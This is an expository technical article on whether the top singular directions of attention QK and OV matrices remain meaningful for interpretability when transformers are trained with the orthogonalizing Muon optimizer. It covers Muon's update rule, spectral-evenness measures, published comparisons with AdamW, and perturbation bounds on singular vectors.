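# Interpretability of top singular directions in transformers trained with orthogonalized optimizers

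## Singular directions, attention circuits and the Muon optimizer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost every large language model, most of those parts are weight matrices, which are grids of learned numbers that turn one vector into another. These grids often have thousands of rows and columns, and nobody can make sense of them entry by entry. In one family of methods, researchers use singular value decomposition (SVD) to split each matrix into a sum of simple terms, ordered by strength, and look for meaning in the strongest ones. The input and output directions of those terms are the matrix's top singular directions.

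Many of these methods were developed when developers trained practically every large language model with the optimizers Adam and AdamW. An optimizer is the rule that turns measurements of a model's error into changes to its weights. Since late 2024, a growing number of developers have switched to Muon, which gives all the directions in a weight matrix's update nearly the same strength. Muon and similar optimizers are called *orthogonalized optimizers*. If the directions in the trained weights are also closer in strength, the strongest terms stand out less, and it is no longer obvious that they deserve special attention.

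### The singular value decomposition

Any matrix W of rank r equals a sum of r terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The vectors v₁, v₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of u₁, u₂, …. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values, which are all positive, and the full list of them is the spectrum. When W acts on an input x, the i-th term takes the dot product vᵢ·x, which measures how much of x lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. Because the vᵢ are perpendicular, an input along v₃ produces output only from the third term. The decomposition is commonly written W = USVᵀ, where the columns of U are the uᵢ, the columns of V are the vᵢ, and S has the singular values on its diagonal.

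Two standard facts explain why people start with the top singular directions. First, the squared singular values add up to the sum of W's squared entries, called the matrix's energy, so each term accounts for a definite share of it. Second, for any k, the first k terms add up to the rank-k matrix closest to W in squared error. If the first three terms account for 95% of the energy, then three pairs of directions nearly reproduce W.

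Both facts concern only the matrix W. A large σᵢ means that W would strongly amplify an input along vᵢ, but the model may never produce such an input.

### Query-key and output-value matrices

A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that each layer reads by a linear projection and writes to by addition. Only attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V (query, key and value), project a vector from the residual stream's width d down to a much smaller head dimension h. The fourth, the output matrix W_O, maps from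 h back up to d.

These four matrices only ever act in pairs. When a token with vector x looks at a token with vector y, the head computes the score xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, and a softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The product W_QᵀW_K is the query-key (QK) matrix, which determines how strongly one token attends to another. Writing it by SVD turns the score into

σ₁(u₁·x)(v₁·y) + σ₂(u₂·x)(v₂·y) + …

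so each term matches one direction in the attending token against one direction in the token it attends to. (Many recent models also rotate queries and keys according to position, in which case the effective product depends on the distance between the two tokens.) The other pair gives the output-value (OV) matrix, W_O W_V. It determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, and here each singular term reads one direction from the source token and writes one direction at the destination.

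Both products are d × d, but neither can have a rank above h, because each maps its input through an h-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common head dimensions. In a model of width 768 with 64-dimensional heads, a head's OV matrix has 589,824 entries but at most 64 non-zero singular values. The SVD is appealing for attention heads in large part because a person can go through 64 terms.

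One reason to decompose the products rather than the four individual matrices is that W_Q and W_K can change without affecting the model's behavior. Applying the same rotation to a head's query and key vectors changes both matrices but leaves their product the same.

### How Muon updates a matrix

At each training step, the training program computes a gradient G for every weight matrix, which is the change that would raise the model's error fastest. Adam handles each entry of G separately, dividing a running average of the entry by an estimate of its typical size. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Neither optimizer uses the fact that the entries form a matrix.

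Keller Jordan and collaborators published Muon in 2024. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, adapted it for large training runs at Moonshot AI. Their version works as follows for an m × n weight matrix W.

1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of the old ones, the momentum: B ← μB + G, with μ = 0.95.
2. Take the SVD of the momentum, B = USVᵀ, and replace B by O = UVᵀ.
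3. Multiply O by 0.2·√max(m, n).
4. Update the weights: W ← W − η(0.2·√max(m, n)·O + λW), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay.

(In practice they use a "Nesterov" variant, which feeds μB + G into the second step instead of B.)

Muon's distinctive step is the second, which keeps the singular directions of the momentum and discards the singular values. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) defines the aim as setting every non-zero singular value of the update to one. The result, UVᵀ, is the semi-orthogonal matrix nearest to B, where semi-orthogonal means that the rows or columns are perpendicular unit vectors. *Spectral Allocation* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers by step size. Plain gradient descent with momentum moves along each singular direction in proportion to its singular value, Adam reduces that imbalance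 without removing it, and Muon moves equally far along all of them.

Computing an SVD for every matrix at every step would be far too slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides B by the square root of its energy, so that no singular value exceeds one, and then applies

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. If one substitutes X = USVᵀ, U and V come through unchanged and each singular value s turns into as + bs³ + cs⁵. A singular value of 0.5 ends up at about 0.77 after five rounds, and one of 0.01 at about 0.70, so a fifty-fold difference shrinks to roughly ten percent. A value of 0.0001, though, only gets to about 0.05. The values that do converge scatter between roughly 0.68 and 1.20, which is why the accurate description of a Muon update is "nearly equal" singular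 values and not "equal". Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds orthogonalize more accurately than five but don't produce a better model, and they stayed with five. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten.

The scaling in the third step corrects for the matrix's shape. A full-rank semi-orthogonal m × n matrix has energy min(m, n) spread over mn entries, so its root-mean-square entry is 1/√max(m, n), and large matrices would get very small updates without scaling. Multiplying by √max(m, n) removes this dependence on shape. The factor 0.2 then brings the entries to the typical size of AdamW updates, so developers can reuse the learning rates and weight decay they tuned for AdamW. *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the same factor for Moonshot's later model Kimi K2, and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4. The scaling doesn't affect the evenness of the update because it multiplies the whole matrix by one number.

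The original Muon had no weight decay. Liu and colleagues added it after they saw weights and layer outputs grow beyond the range that 16-bit numbers represent precisely, and Muon's lead over AdamW shrink in longer runs. When they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, Muon with weight decay reached a lower final validation loss than either AdamW or Muon without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every singular value of W by the same proportion, so applying it once does not change their relative sizes.

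Muon-trained weights need not have flat spectra, even though the singular values of each update are roughly equal. The weights are the sum of a random starting matrix and many thousands of updates, and that sum depends on which directions persist. Suppose, ignoring weight decay, that one pair of directions appears in every update for 10,000 steps with the same sign, while another appears just as often with a random sign. The first accumulates 10,000 units of weight and the second about 100. Only measurement can show how uneven the spectra are in real models.

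In attention heads, Muon orthogonalizes the updates to the individual matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, not the updates to the QK and OV products. Take a two-dimensional head whose query and key matrices both have singular values 2 and 1. If their top singular directions align in the head's shared space, the QK matrix has singular values 4 and 1. If the top direction of each aligns with the bottom direction of the other, the QK matrix has singular values 2 and 2. The singular values of W_Q and W_K therefore don't determine those of the QK matrix, which is the matrix an interpretability researcher would decompose.

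### Which weights Muon trains

In *Muon optimizer*, the method's code repository, Jordan reserves Muon for internal parameters with at least two dimensions and leaves embeddings, output layers, and scalar or vector parameters to AdamW. Later work mostly follows this division. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) recommends Muon for attention projections and for the feed-forward matrices of expert blocks. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) uses AdamW for the embedding, the output layer, and the scale vectors, or gains, that multiply activations coordinate by coordinate.

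A "Muon-trained" model is always a hybrid, because AdamW trains some of its matrices, including the unembedding, the output matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This matters for any method that uses the unembedding to translate a singular direction from a Muon-trained matrix into words.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained 160-million-parameter models with Muon on some matrices and Adam on the rest. In models with ordinary, ungated feed-forward layers, the validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam everywhere and 3.57 with Muon on all attention and feed-forward matrices. It was 3.89 with Muon on only the query and key matrices, and 3.59 with Muon on all attention and feed-forward matrices except those two. Models with gated layers show the same pattern.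 At this scale, nearly all the benefit comes from using Muon on the value, output and feed-forward matrices. A developer could in principle keep AdamW for the query and key matrices and lose little, so it is worth checking which optimizer trained each matrix before interpreting a model's spectra.

### Adoption in large models

The first large demonstration of Muon was Moonshot's Moonlight, which Liu and colleagues trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks, so only about 3 billion of its roughly 16 billion parameters are active at a time. In separate scaling experiments on dense models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon reaches the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the training computation. They also trained Moonlight-A with AdamW and otherwise identical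 settings, and compared it with Moonlight at 1.2 trillion tokens. A clean comparison of singular directions would need matched pairs like this, which are rare at this size.

Moonshot then used Muon at the trillion-parameter scale. *Dion3* (2026) attributes that success partly to fortunate circumstances, including an architecture whose individual matrices are small, so the Newton–Schulz iteration takes little compute. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using Muon as the primary optimizer throughout training. Dragutinović and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 and NanoChat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source chatbot project, among the models that use it. GLM-4.5 also uses Muon. Outsiders can only speculate about models whose makers don't publish their training recipes. PyTorch, the standard deep-learning library, now includes Muon, with a choice between the original scaling and Moonshot's.

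Some of these recipes also adjust the query and key weights directly. Attention scores tend to grow very large under Muon, so Motif 3's developers use QK-Clip, which rescales these weights when the largest score exceeds a threshold (100 during main pre-training, 200 in the long-context stage). If the clip multiplies a head's whole query or key matrix by one number, it scales the QK matrix without changing its singular directions or their relative strengths.

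### Measuring how evenly a matrix spreads its energy

Comparing spectra requires summarizing each list of singular values as a single number. Four common measures do this, all based on the energy shares qᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²), which sum to one.

- *Effective rank* is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ). It runs from 1, when one direction holds everything, to n, when all n directions hold the same.
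- *Normalized SVD entropy* is the same entropy divided by its largest possible value, log n, so that it runs from 0 to 1.
- *Stable rank* is the total energy divided by the largest squared singular value, which is simply 1/q₁.
- *Top-k energy* is the sum of the k largest shares.

A matrix with four singular directions is enough to show how they behave.

| Energy shares | Effective rank | Stable rank | Normalized entropy | Top-1 energy |
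| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.60 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the leading singular value is about ten times each of the others, and both ranks are close to one. In the last row, all four singular values are equal and both ranks are four. The middle row has an effective rank that is 90% of the maximum, yet no two of its singular values are close, so the order of its directions is still well defined. A high effective rank therefore means that the energy is spread out, but neighbouring singular values can still be distinct.

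The two ranks can also differ widely. Take a head with 64 directions in which one holds half the energy and the other 63 share the rest equally. The stable rank is 2, because it depends only on the largest share. The effective rank is about 15.9, because the entropy also counts the 63 smaller shares. The same head could therefore be described as dominated by one direction or as fairly diffuse, depending on which rank is reported.

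Definitions of effective rank also vary. Some authors compute it from the singular values rather than their squares, which changes the 1.18 in the first row to about 2.2. For a QK or OV matrix, n should be the head dimension rather than the model width, since the remaining singular values are zero by construction.

The top direction accounts for nearly all of the matrix in the first row, so researchers have a clear reason to study it. In the last row, an SVD routine still returns a first direction, but both the directions and their order are arbitrary. Weights in trained models lie between these extremes, and Muon usually makes their singular values more even. When many directions have similar singular values, the top one may not be especially meaningful.

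## How evenly Muon-trained weights spread their energy

At least five research groups have compared the singular values of language models trained with Muon to those of models trained with Adam or AdamW, and all of them found flatter spectra under Muon. One group also describes Muon-trained weights as strongly low-rank. Both descriptions are accurate, because the spectra are flatter than under Adam or AdamW but still far from perfectly flat. However, these groups measured whole weight matrices, while many singular-direction methods work on single attention heads, and a head's spectrum doesn't follow directly from that of the full matrix.

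### Comparisons with Adam and AdamW

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They trained their 160-million-parameter model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and tracked its spectra throughout training, averaging over ten random seeds. They measured normalized SVD entropy, effective rank, the energy in the top ten directions, and the ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile of each matrix's squared singular values. This ratio is one for a flat spectrum, and a few extreme singular values hardly affect it.

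Muon gave the value, output and feed-forward matrices flatter singular value spectra than Adam did by all four measures, in models with and without gated feed-forward layers. Muon's results barely varied between seeds, while Adam's depended on the seed and fluctuated during training. A 0.7-billion-parameter model showed the same difference in entropy and effective rank. Wang and colleagues state that Muon also flattened the spectra of the query and key matrices, but they give no figures.

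The comparison used no weight decay for either optimizer, which isolates the effect of the update rules. Large training runs normally use weight decay, which gradually erases the random starting matrix and the oldest updates, so the difference between the optimizers could be larger or smaller in those runs.

The flatter query and key matrices seem to improve the model only slightly. When Wang and colleagues used Muon on those two alone, validation loss improved by only about 9% as much as when they used it on all attention and feed-forward matrices. Using Muon on only the value and output matrices, which hold the same number of parameters, gave 45% of the full improvement (a loss of 3.76, against 3.92 with Adam everywhere). Most of that gain came with Muon on the output matrix alone (3.77, against 3.83 for the value matrix alone). The largest attention scores stayed between 5.6 and 8.4 in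 every layer, so unstable attention doesn't explain the weak result for queries and keys. A flatter QK matrix is therefore poor evidence that a head uses more directions. The extra spread may just be a by-product of Muon's update rule, which changes the weights equally in all directions.

In the other matrices, the extra spread may well be useful. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture to answer questions about synthetic biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others. For the rarest people, each with six question-answer pairs, the model got the first token of the answer right 98% of the time with Muon and 26% with Adam. Using Muon only on the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave 95%, while using it only on the query and key matrices gave 29%. Both optimizers learned the common biographies almost perfectly. These results fit the idea that a flatter spectrum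 leaves more room for rare facts, in which case reading only the top few directions would miss them. But nobody has traced a particular fact to a particular singular direction in these models.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, provide better evidence on queries and keys. They trained two 561-million-parameter NanoChat models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam. They tuned both to similar scores on a general benchmark, so the spectra are less likely to differ only because one model is better. The query, key and value matrices all had higher stable rank and SVD entropy under Muon. Each matrix still combines all heads, and Qu and colleagues did not decompose the QK products.

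The best source of measurements on finished models is *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026). They trained GPT-2-small (width 768) with each optimizer, and the mean stable rank across all linear layers was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon.

Stable rank can be converted into the ratio of the largest singular value to the root-mean-square singular value. In a matrix with 768 singular values, this ratio is 3.4 for a stable rank of 65.75 and 2.6 for a stable rank of 114.72. The largest singular value in the Muon-trained model is therefore still well above the typical one, but by a smaller margin.

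Liu, Wang and Zhang also report what they call singular sparsity, the mean singular value divided by the root-mean-square singular value, which equals one for a flat spectrum. It was 0.837 for AdamW and 0.875 for Muon. In a matrix with exactly the AdamW value, the standard deviation of the singular values would be 65% of their mean, compared with 55% for the Muon value. The two optimizers differ less on this measure, which uses the whole spectrum, than on stable rank.

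Moonshot's researchers had already compared SVD entropy in their own, much larger models, and Qu and colleagues describe Moonshot's result as similar to their own. Wang and colleagues object that Moonshot's analysis pooled different kinds of matrices, which hides where the difference in entropy arises. Moonshot also studied mixture-of-experts models, whose many small expert matrices may not behave like the larger matrices of a dense model.

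### Flatter than AdamW, but still uneven

In *NuMuon*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) studied how compressible Muon-trained models are. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model, on 16.8 billion tokens and divided each matrix's stable rank by its maximum possible rank. In the feed-forward matrices, this ratio was somewhat higher with Muon than with AdamW, but far below one with both. The results for the other matrices were similar. Stable rank was also a small fraction of the maximum in Moonshot's much larger Moonlight and Kimi K2.

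The comparison between optimizers is less controlled here than in NanoChat. Dolatabadi and colleagues used different learning-rate schedules for AdamW and Muon, and they list a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon but none for AdamW. The models also differed considerably in quality, with WikiText2 test perplexities of 25.39 for AdamW and 19.20 for Muon (lower is better). These differences don't affect the finding that Muon's stable ranks are far below the maximum, because it doesn't depend on the AdamW runs.

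The GPT-2 figures fit both descriptions. Muon's average stable rank is 74% higher than AdamW's and still only 15% of 768.

A large square matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has a stable rank of only about a quarter of the maximum, because its largest singular value is about twice the root-mean-square one. A random matrix is therefore a better baseline than the maximum for judging whether training has made the energy less even. For the matrix shapes inside GPT-2-small's layers, random entries would give stable ranks between roughly 190 and 340. The averages for Muon and AdamW are both well below that range, so training concentrated the energy under both optimizers, and did so more under AdamW.

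How even the spectrum looks depends just as much on the measure. The same random square matrix has an effective rank of about 61% of its size, but at width 768 its normalized SVD entropy is about 0.92.

A low stable rank doesn't guarantee that a low-rank approximation will work. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 5 and the rest equal to 1. Its stable rank is 41, but its effective rank is 947, and the best rank-41 approximation captures only 6% of its energy. Dolatabadi and colleagues infer from low stable ranks that Muon-trained weights should compress well, and their tests support this at moderate compression rates but not at high ones. Stable rank also contains almost no information about whether the second direction differs from the third, or the tenth from the eleventh.

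### Why equal steps leave unequal singular values

Changing the spectrum of the update steps can change the spectrum of the weights. Dolatabadi and colleagues built NuMuon, a variant of Muon that moves the weights equally far along the top k singular directions of the momentum and not at all along the others. When they fixed k at 5%, 25%, 50% or 80% of full rank, smaller k gave weights with lower stable rank.

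*HTMuon* (Pang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) kept every direction but raised the momentum's singular values to the power 0.125 instead of setting them all to one. This shrinks a thousandfold difference between two singular values to a factor of 2.4. The trained weights had heavier-tailed spectra than Muon's, with more of their energy in unusually large singular values. The models were also slightly better, with a perplexity of 27.88 against Muon's 28.80 at 60 million parameters and 16.79 against 16.81 at 350 million. A flatter weight spectrum is therefore not a reliable sign of a better model.

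The final spectrum depends on what the layer has to learn as well as on the optimizer's steps. Two simplified problems with exact solutions lead to opposite results. In one, Wang and colleagues analyzed a single matrix that stores many facts, each with input and output directions perpendicular to those of the other facts. The common facts have the largest singular values in the gradient. Muon discards those values and strengthens all the facts at nearly the same rate at every step, so the singular values of the weights end up nearly equal. With their simplified version of Adam, the outcome depends on how the facts' vectors overlap in individual coordinates. For one choice of vectors, the update's smallest singular value is at most a quarter of its largest.

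Qu and colleagues studied a matrix that only has to map one input x to one output y. The gradient then has a single non-zero singular value. Muon sets that value to one and leaves the zeros unchanged, so the weights converge to the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖². A simplified Adam converges to a different rank-one matrix. Muon therefore produces a matrix with nearly equal singular values when many directions need equal weight, and a rank-one matrix when only one direction matters. Layers in a language model presumably fall between these two cases.

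Rows of a weight matrix can also grow at different rates. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (*Muown*, 2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model using Muon without weight decay and found that the largest singular values kept rising in step with the length of each matrix's longest row. When they held the row lengths at their initial values, the steady rise disappeared. If a matrix's rows are perpendicular, its singular values equal the row lengths, so unequal row growth is enough to make a spectrum uneven. The experiment explains why the top singular value grows, but it doesn't establish how much of the unevenness in the rest of the spectrum comes from row lengths.

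### From whole matrices to attention heads

A head's query weights W_Q and key weights W_K each have h rows and d columns, where h is the head dimension and d is the model width. In most implementations, they are slices of larger matrices that hold the rows for every head in the layer. Inferring the spectrum of a QK matrix from the measurements above therefore requires knowing how the spectra of two slices determine the spectrum of their product, and how the spectrum of a large matrix constrains its slices.

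Suppose first that the rows of each slice are perpendicular unit vectors, so that W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ both equal the h × h identity matrix. For the QK matrix M = W_QᵀW_K,

MMᵀ = W_QᵀW_KW_KᵀW_Q = W_QᵀW_Q

The matrix on the right is a projection onto an h-dimensional subspace, so its eigenvalues are h ones and d − h zeros. All h non-zero singular values of M are therefore one. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by position in many recent models, changes the product to W_QᵀRW_K, where R is an h × h rotation. In MMᵀ the rotation appears as RRᵀ, which is the identity, so the spectrum is flat at every distance between the two tokens.

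Real slices aren't perfectly flat, and for them one can write W_Q = U_QS_QV_Qᵀ and W_K = U_KS_KV_Kᵀ. Then

M = V_Q(S_QTS_K)V_Kᵀ, with T = U_QᵀU_K

or T = U_QᵀRU_K with rotary encoding. The outer factors have perpendicular unit columns and don't affect the singular values, so the non-zero singular values of M are those of the h × h matrix in parentheses. When that matrix acts on a vector, S_K stretches it by a factor between the key slice's smallest and largest singular values, T leaves its length unchanged, and S_Q stretches it again. As long as both slices have full rank, this gives

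σ_min(W_Q)·σ_min(W_K) ≤ σᵢ(M) ≤ σ_max(W_Q)·σ_max(W_K)

for i = 1, …, h. If the singular values of each slice lie within a factor of 1.5 of each other, those of the QK matrix lie within a factor of 2.25. If they span a factor of ten in each slice, the QK matrix can span anything from one to a hundred, depending on T. The geometric mean of its singular values doesn't depend on T at all, because T has determinant 1 or −1. The way the two slices line up can spread the singular values apart or bring them together around that mean. With rotary encoding, T depends on the distance between tokens, so one head can have a more even spectrum at some distances than at others.

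The same bounds hold for the OV matrix W_OW_V, without the rotation. If a model multiplies queries or keys by learned gains, one has to multiply those gains into the slices before applying the QK bounds, since the gains stretch some coordinates more than others.

On the second question, if the large matrix has no more rows than columns, as when it is square and nearly orthogonal, a row slice is at least as flat as the whole. Let W contain the query rows for all heads, with singular values between a and b, and let W_Q be the h rows for one head. Any unit vector z with h entries can be padded with zeros in the other heads' positions to give a unit vector z′ with one entry for each row of W. Then W_Qᵀz = Wᵀz′, which has length between a and b, so every singular value of W_Q also lies between a and b.

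This guarantee fails when the matrix has more rows than columns. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, has 16 query heads of dimension 128 and a width of 1,024, so its query matrix is 2,048 × 1,024. Even if all the singular values of such a matrix are equal, its rows can't all be perpendicular, so a head's slice can have quite unequal singular values. The guarantee does apply to the model's key matrix, which is square because there are only 8 key heads.

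Fused matrices have the same problem. GPT-2's code stores a layer's query, key and value weights as one matrix, three times as long on one side as on the other. A toy version with a width of two and a single two-dimensional head can be built by stacking three diagonal blocks, one each for the query, key and value weights.

| Block | First diagonal entry | Second diagonal entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
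| Query | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Key | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Value | 1/3 | √7/3 |

The squares in each column add up to one, so both singular values of the stacked 6 × 2 matrix equal one. The QK matrix, however, has singular values 4/9 and 1/9, so its top direction is four times as strong as the other. A developer who applies Muon to the fused matrix can therefore get uneven query and key updates even when the overall update has equal singular values.

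These results apply most directly to Muon's updates, which are close to semi-orthogonal. When the query matrix is square, each head's part of an update already spreads its energy about as evenly as the whole update, even though Muon doesn't orthogonalize each head separately. Doing so would still change the update, because the rows of different heads would no longer have to be perpendicular. It would affect the evenness of a head's update more when the matrix is tall or fused.

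Trained weights are much less even than the updates, as the GPT-2 figures show, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful for them. A square matrix can have singular values close to zero, and the lower bound a is then also close to zero. A single number for the whole matrix is then compatible with very different heads. For example, in a 768 × 768 query matrix for 12 heads of dimension 64, with one singular value of 10 and all others equal to 1, the result for each head depends on where the output side of the strong direction lies.

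| Location of the strong direction | Stable rank of the whole matrix (maximum 768) | Stable rank of each head's slice (maximum 64) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally spread over all 12 heads | 8.7 | 7.8 in every head |
| Entirely within one head | 8.7 | 1.6 in that head, 64 in the other 11 |

In the second case, a researcher would find one head with an obvious top direction and eleven heads with none.

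Slicing can also make a spectrum look flatter, regardless of the optimizer. The singular values of a random 768 × 768 matrix range from almost zero to about twice their root-mean-square value, while those of a 64-row slice range from roughly 0.71 to 1.29 times that value. Because thin random matrices already have fairly flat spectra, any comparison of heads should include an untrained model as a baseline.

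The closest measurement to a head-sized one comes from fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. With an inner dimension of 8, the thin matrices had stable ranks of about 6 to 7 under Muon and 3 to 5 under Adam, out of a maximum of 8. Their normalized entropy was about 0.98 to 1.0 under Muon and 0.80 to 0.95 under Adam. A head's QK matrix is also a product of two thin matrices, so this suggests that Muon can make such factors very flat. But one of the LoRA matrices starts out random, which makes it nearly flat before training, and the other starts at zero. The fine-tuning was also a single pass through a modest dataset, much less training than pretraining on trillions of tokens.

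Predicting a head's spectrum also requires knowing which matrix Muon orthogonalized, which a model's documentation may not specify. According to *MeqMuon*, implementations reshape or partition larger blocks of weights into two-dimensional matrices before applying Muon. When several devices each hold part of a matrix, a software setting determines how orthogonalization handles the parts. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this choice as a trade-off between exact orthogonalization and communication. Developers usually divide attention weights between devices along head boundaries. If each device orthogonalizes only its own part, the update is flat within each device's group of heads but not necessarily across the layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 among the models pretrained with Muon, but that alone doesn't show whether its developers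 orthogonalized whole matrices or individual heads.

None of the five comparisons with Adam or AdamW breaks its spectra down by head. Doing so would take little compute, since it only requires decomposing the h × h matrix S_QTS_K for each head. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured stable ranks from the weights of Moonlight and Kimi K2, and the same weights are enough to compute per-head spectra. Finding an AdamW-trained counterpart of similar size and quality would be harder.

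## Why nearly equal singular values make individual directions arbitrary

A matrix always has well-defined singular values, but its singular vectors can be ambiguous. When two singular values are equal, infinitely many pairs of directions are equally valid, and an SVD routine returns one of them. When the values are close but not equal, the pair is determined, but a small change to the weights can produce a very different one. A flatter spectrum usually means closer singular values, so a direction that is reliable in an AdamW-trained model may be unreliable in a Muon-trained one. A direction's reliability depends on the gap between its singular value and the nearest other one, and on the size of the weight changes under which it needs to stay stable.

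### Exactly equal singular values

Suppose two singular terms share the singular value σ, so that together they contribute σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Pick any angle φ and define

u₁′ = cos φ·u₁ + sin φ·u₂

u₂′ = −sin φ·u₁ + cos φ·u₂

with the same formulas for v₁′ and v₂′. In the sum u₁′v₁′ᵀ + u₂′v₂′ᵀ the cross terms cancel, and what remains is u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ. The new vectors are also perpendicular and of unit length, so they form an equally valid SVD of the same matrix. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, state the general rule: if a block of singular values is exactly repeated, one can multiply the block's input vectors and output vectors by any common rotation or reflection without changing the matrix.

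Rotating v₁ and v₂ requires the same rotation of u₁ and u₂. The input v₁ + v₂ therefore produces σ(u₁ + u₂) whichever basis the routine returns. The matrix still determines the output for every input, but no direction in the plane of v₁ and v₂ is special. An exact Muon update UVᵀ is the extreme case, because all its non-zero singular values equal one. Any orthonormal basis of its row space can serve as the vᵢ, and the uᵢ are then the outputs those vectors produce.

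### Nearly equal singular values

A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show what happens when the values are close. Take a diagonal matrix with entries a > b > 0, whose singular vectors are the coordinate axes, and add 0.01 in both off-diagonal positions. The top singular vector then turns by an angle θ given by

tan 2θ = 2(0.01)/(a − b)

| Singular values before | Gap | Rotation | Singular values after |
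| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.6° | 2.0001 and 0.9999 |
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9° | 1.1005 and 0.8995 |
| 1.01 and 0.99 | 0.02 | 22.5° | 1.0141 and 0.9859 |
| 1.001 and 0.999 | 0.002 | 42.1° | 1.0100 and 0.9900 |

When the change is small compared with the gap, the rotation in radians is roughly the change divided by the gap. As the gap shrinks to zero, the rotation approaches 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, the new top direction is an equal mixture of the two old ones.

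The singular values themselves change little, because by Weyl's inequality none of them can change by more than ‖E‖, the largest singular value of the added matrix E. The spectrum, and any summary of it such as effective rank, can therefore be reproducible to several digits even when the singular directions are not. *Singular Vectors Under Random Perturbation* (Vu, 2010) gives an example where the spectrum doesn't change at all. The matrix with diagonal entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε and zeros off the diagonal has the same singular values as the matrix with ones on the diagonal and ε off it. The two matrices differ by only ε in each entry, but their top singular vectors are 45 degrees apart, however small ε is.

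Wedin's theorem extends this to matrices of any size. Compare the subspace spanned by the top k singular vectors of W with the corresponding subspace of W + E, and let θ be the largest angle between them. If ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁, then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖)

The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) proves this bound for the input and output sides together. In the first row of the table, with k = 1, the bound allows a rotation of up to 0.58 degrees, and the actual rotation is 0.57 degrees. In the third row, the right-hand side equals one, so the bound allows any rotation up to 90 degrees.

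This is a worst-case bound, and random changes usually do less damage. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that Wedin's bound can be loose or even vacuous for random noise, and derives sharper versions. Vu considers an n × n matrix of low rank r with noise of ±1 in every entry. Wedin's theorem needs a gap of order √n to guarantee that the top vector stays close to its original direction. Vu shows that a gap of order √(r log n) is enough, provided the top singular value is also large. A smaller gap is enough because random noise spreads over all pairs of directions, and only a small part of it mixes any particular two. That reason is relevant here, although the result doesn't transfer directly, since trained weights aren't exactly low-rank and training steps aren't random ±1 noise.

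### Stable groups with unstable members

The example can be extended with a third, much weaker direction, so that the diagonal entries are 1.01, 0.99 and 0.2 and every off-diagonal entry is 0.01. The off-diagonal entries turn the top singular vector by about 23 degrees, but they tilt the plane spanned by the top two vectors by only 1 degree, because the plane's stability depends on the gap between 0.99 and 0.2. Wedin's theorem with k = 2 guarantees that the tilt is at most 1.5 degrees. With k = 1 the theorem doesn't apply, because ‖E‖ is 0.02, the same as the gap between 1.01 and 0.99.

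Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound how far a perturbation of a matrix can move the subspace spanned by any consecutive group of its singular vectors. The bound depends on the gaps between the group's singular values and their neighbors outside the group, not on the gaps inside it. They also show that a suitable rotation or reflection within the group nearly aligns the original vectors with the perturbed ones. So if ten singular values are close to each other but well separated from the rest, the ten-dimensional subspace spanned by their singular vectors is reproducible, even though the individual vectors may not be.

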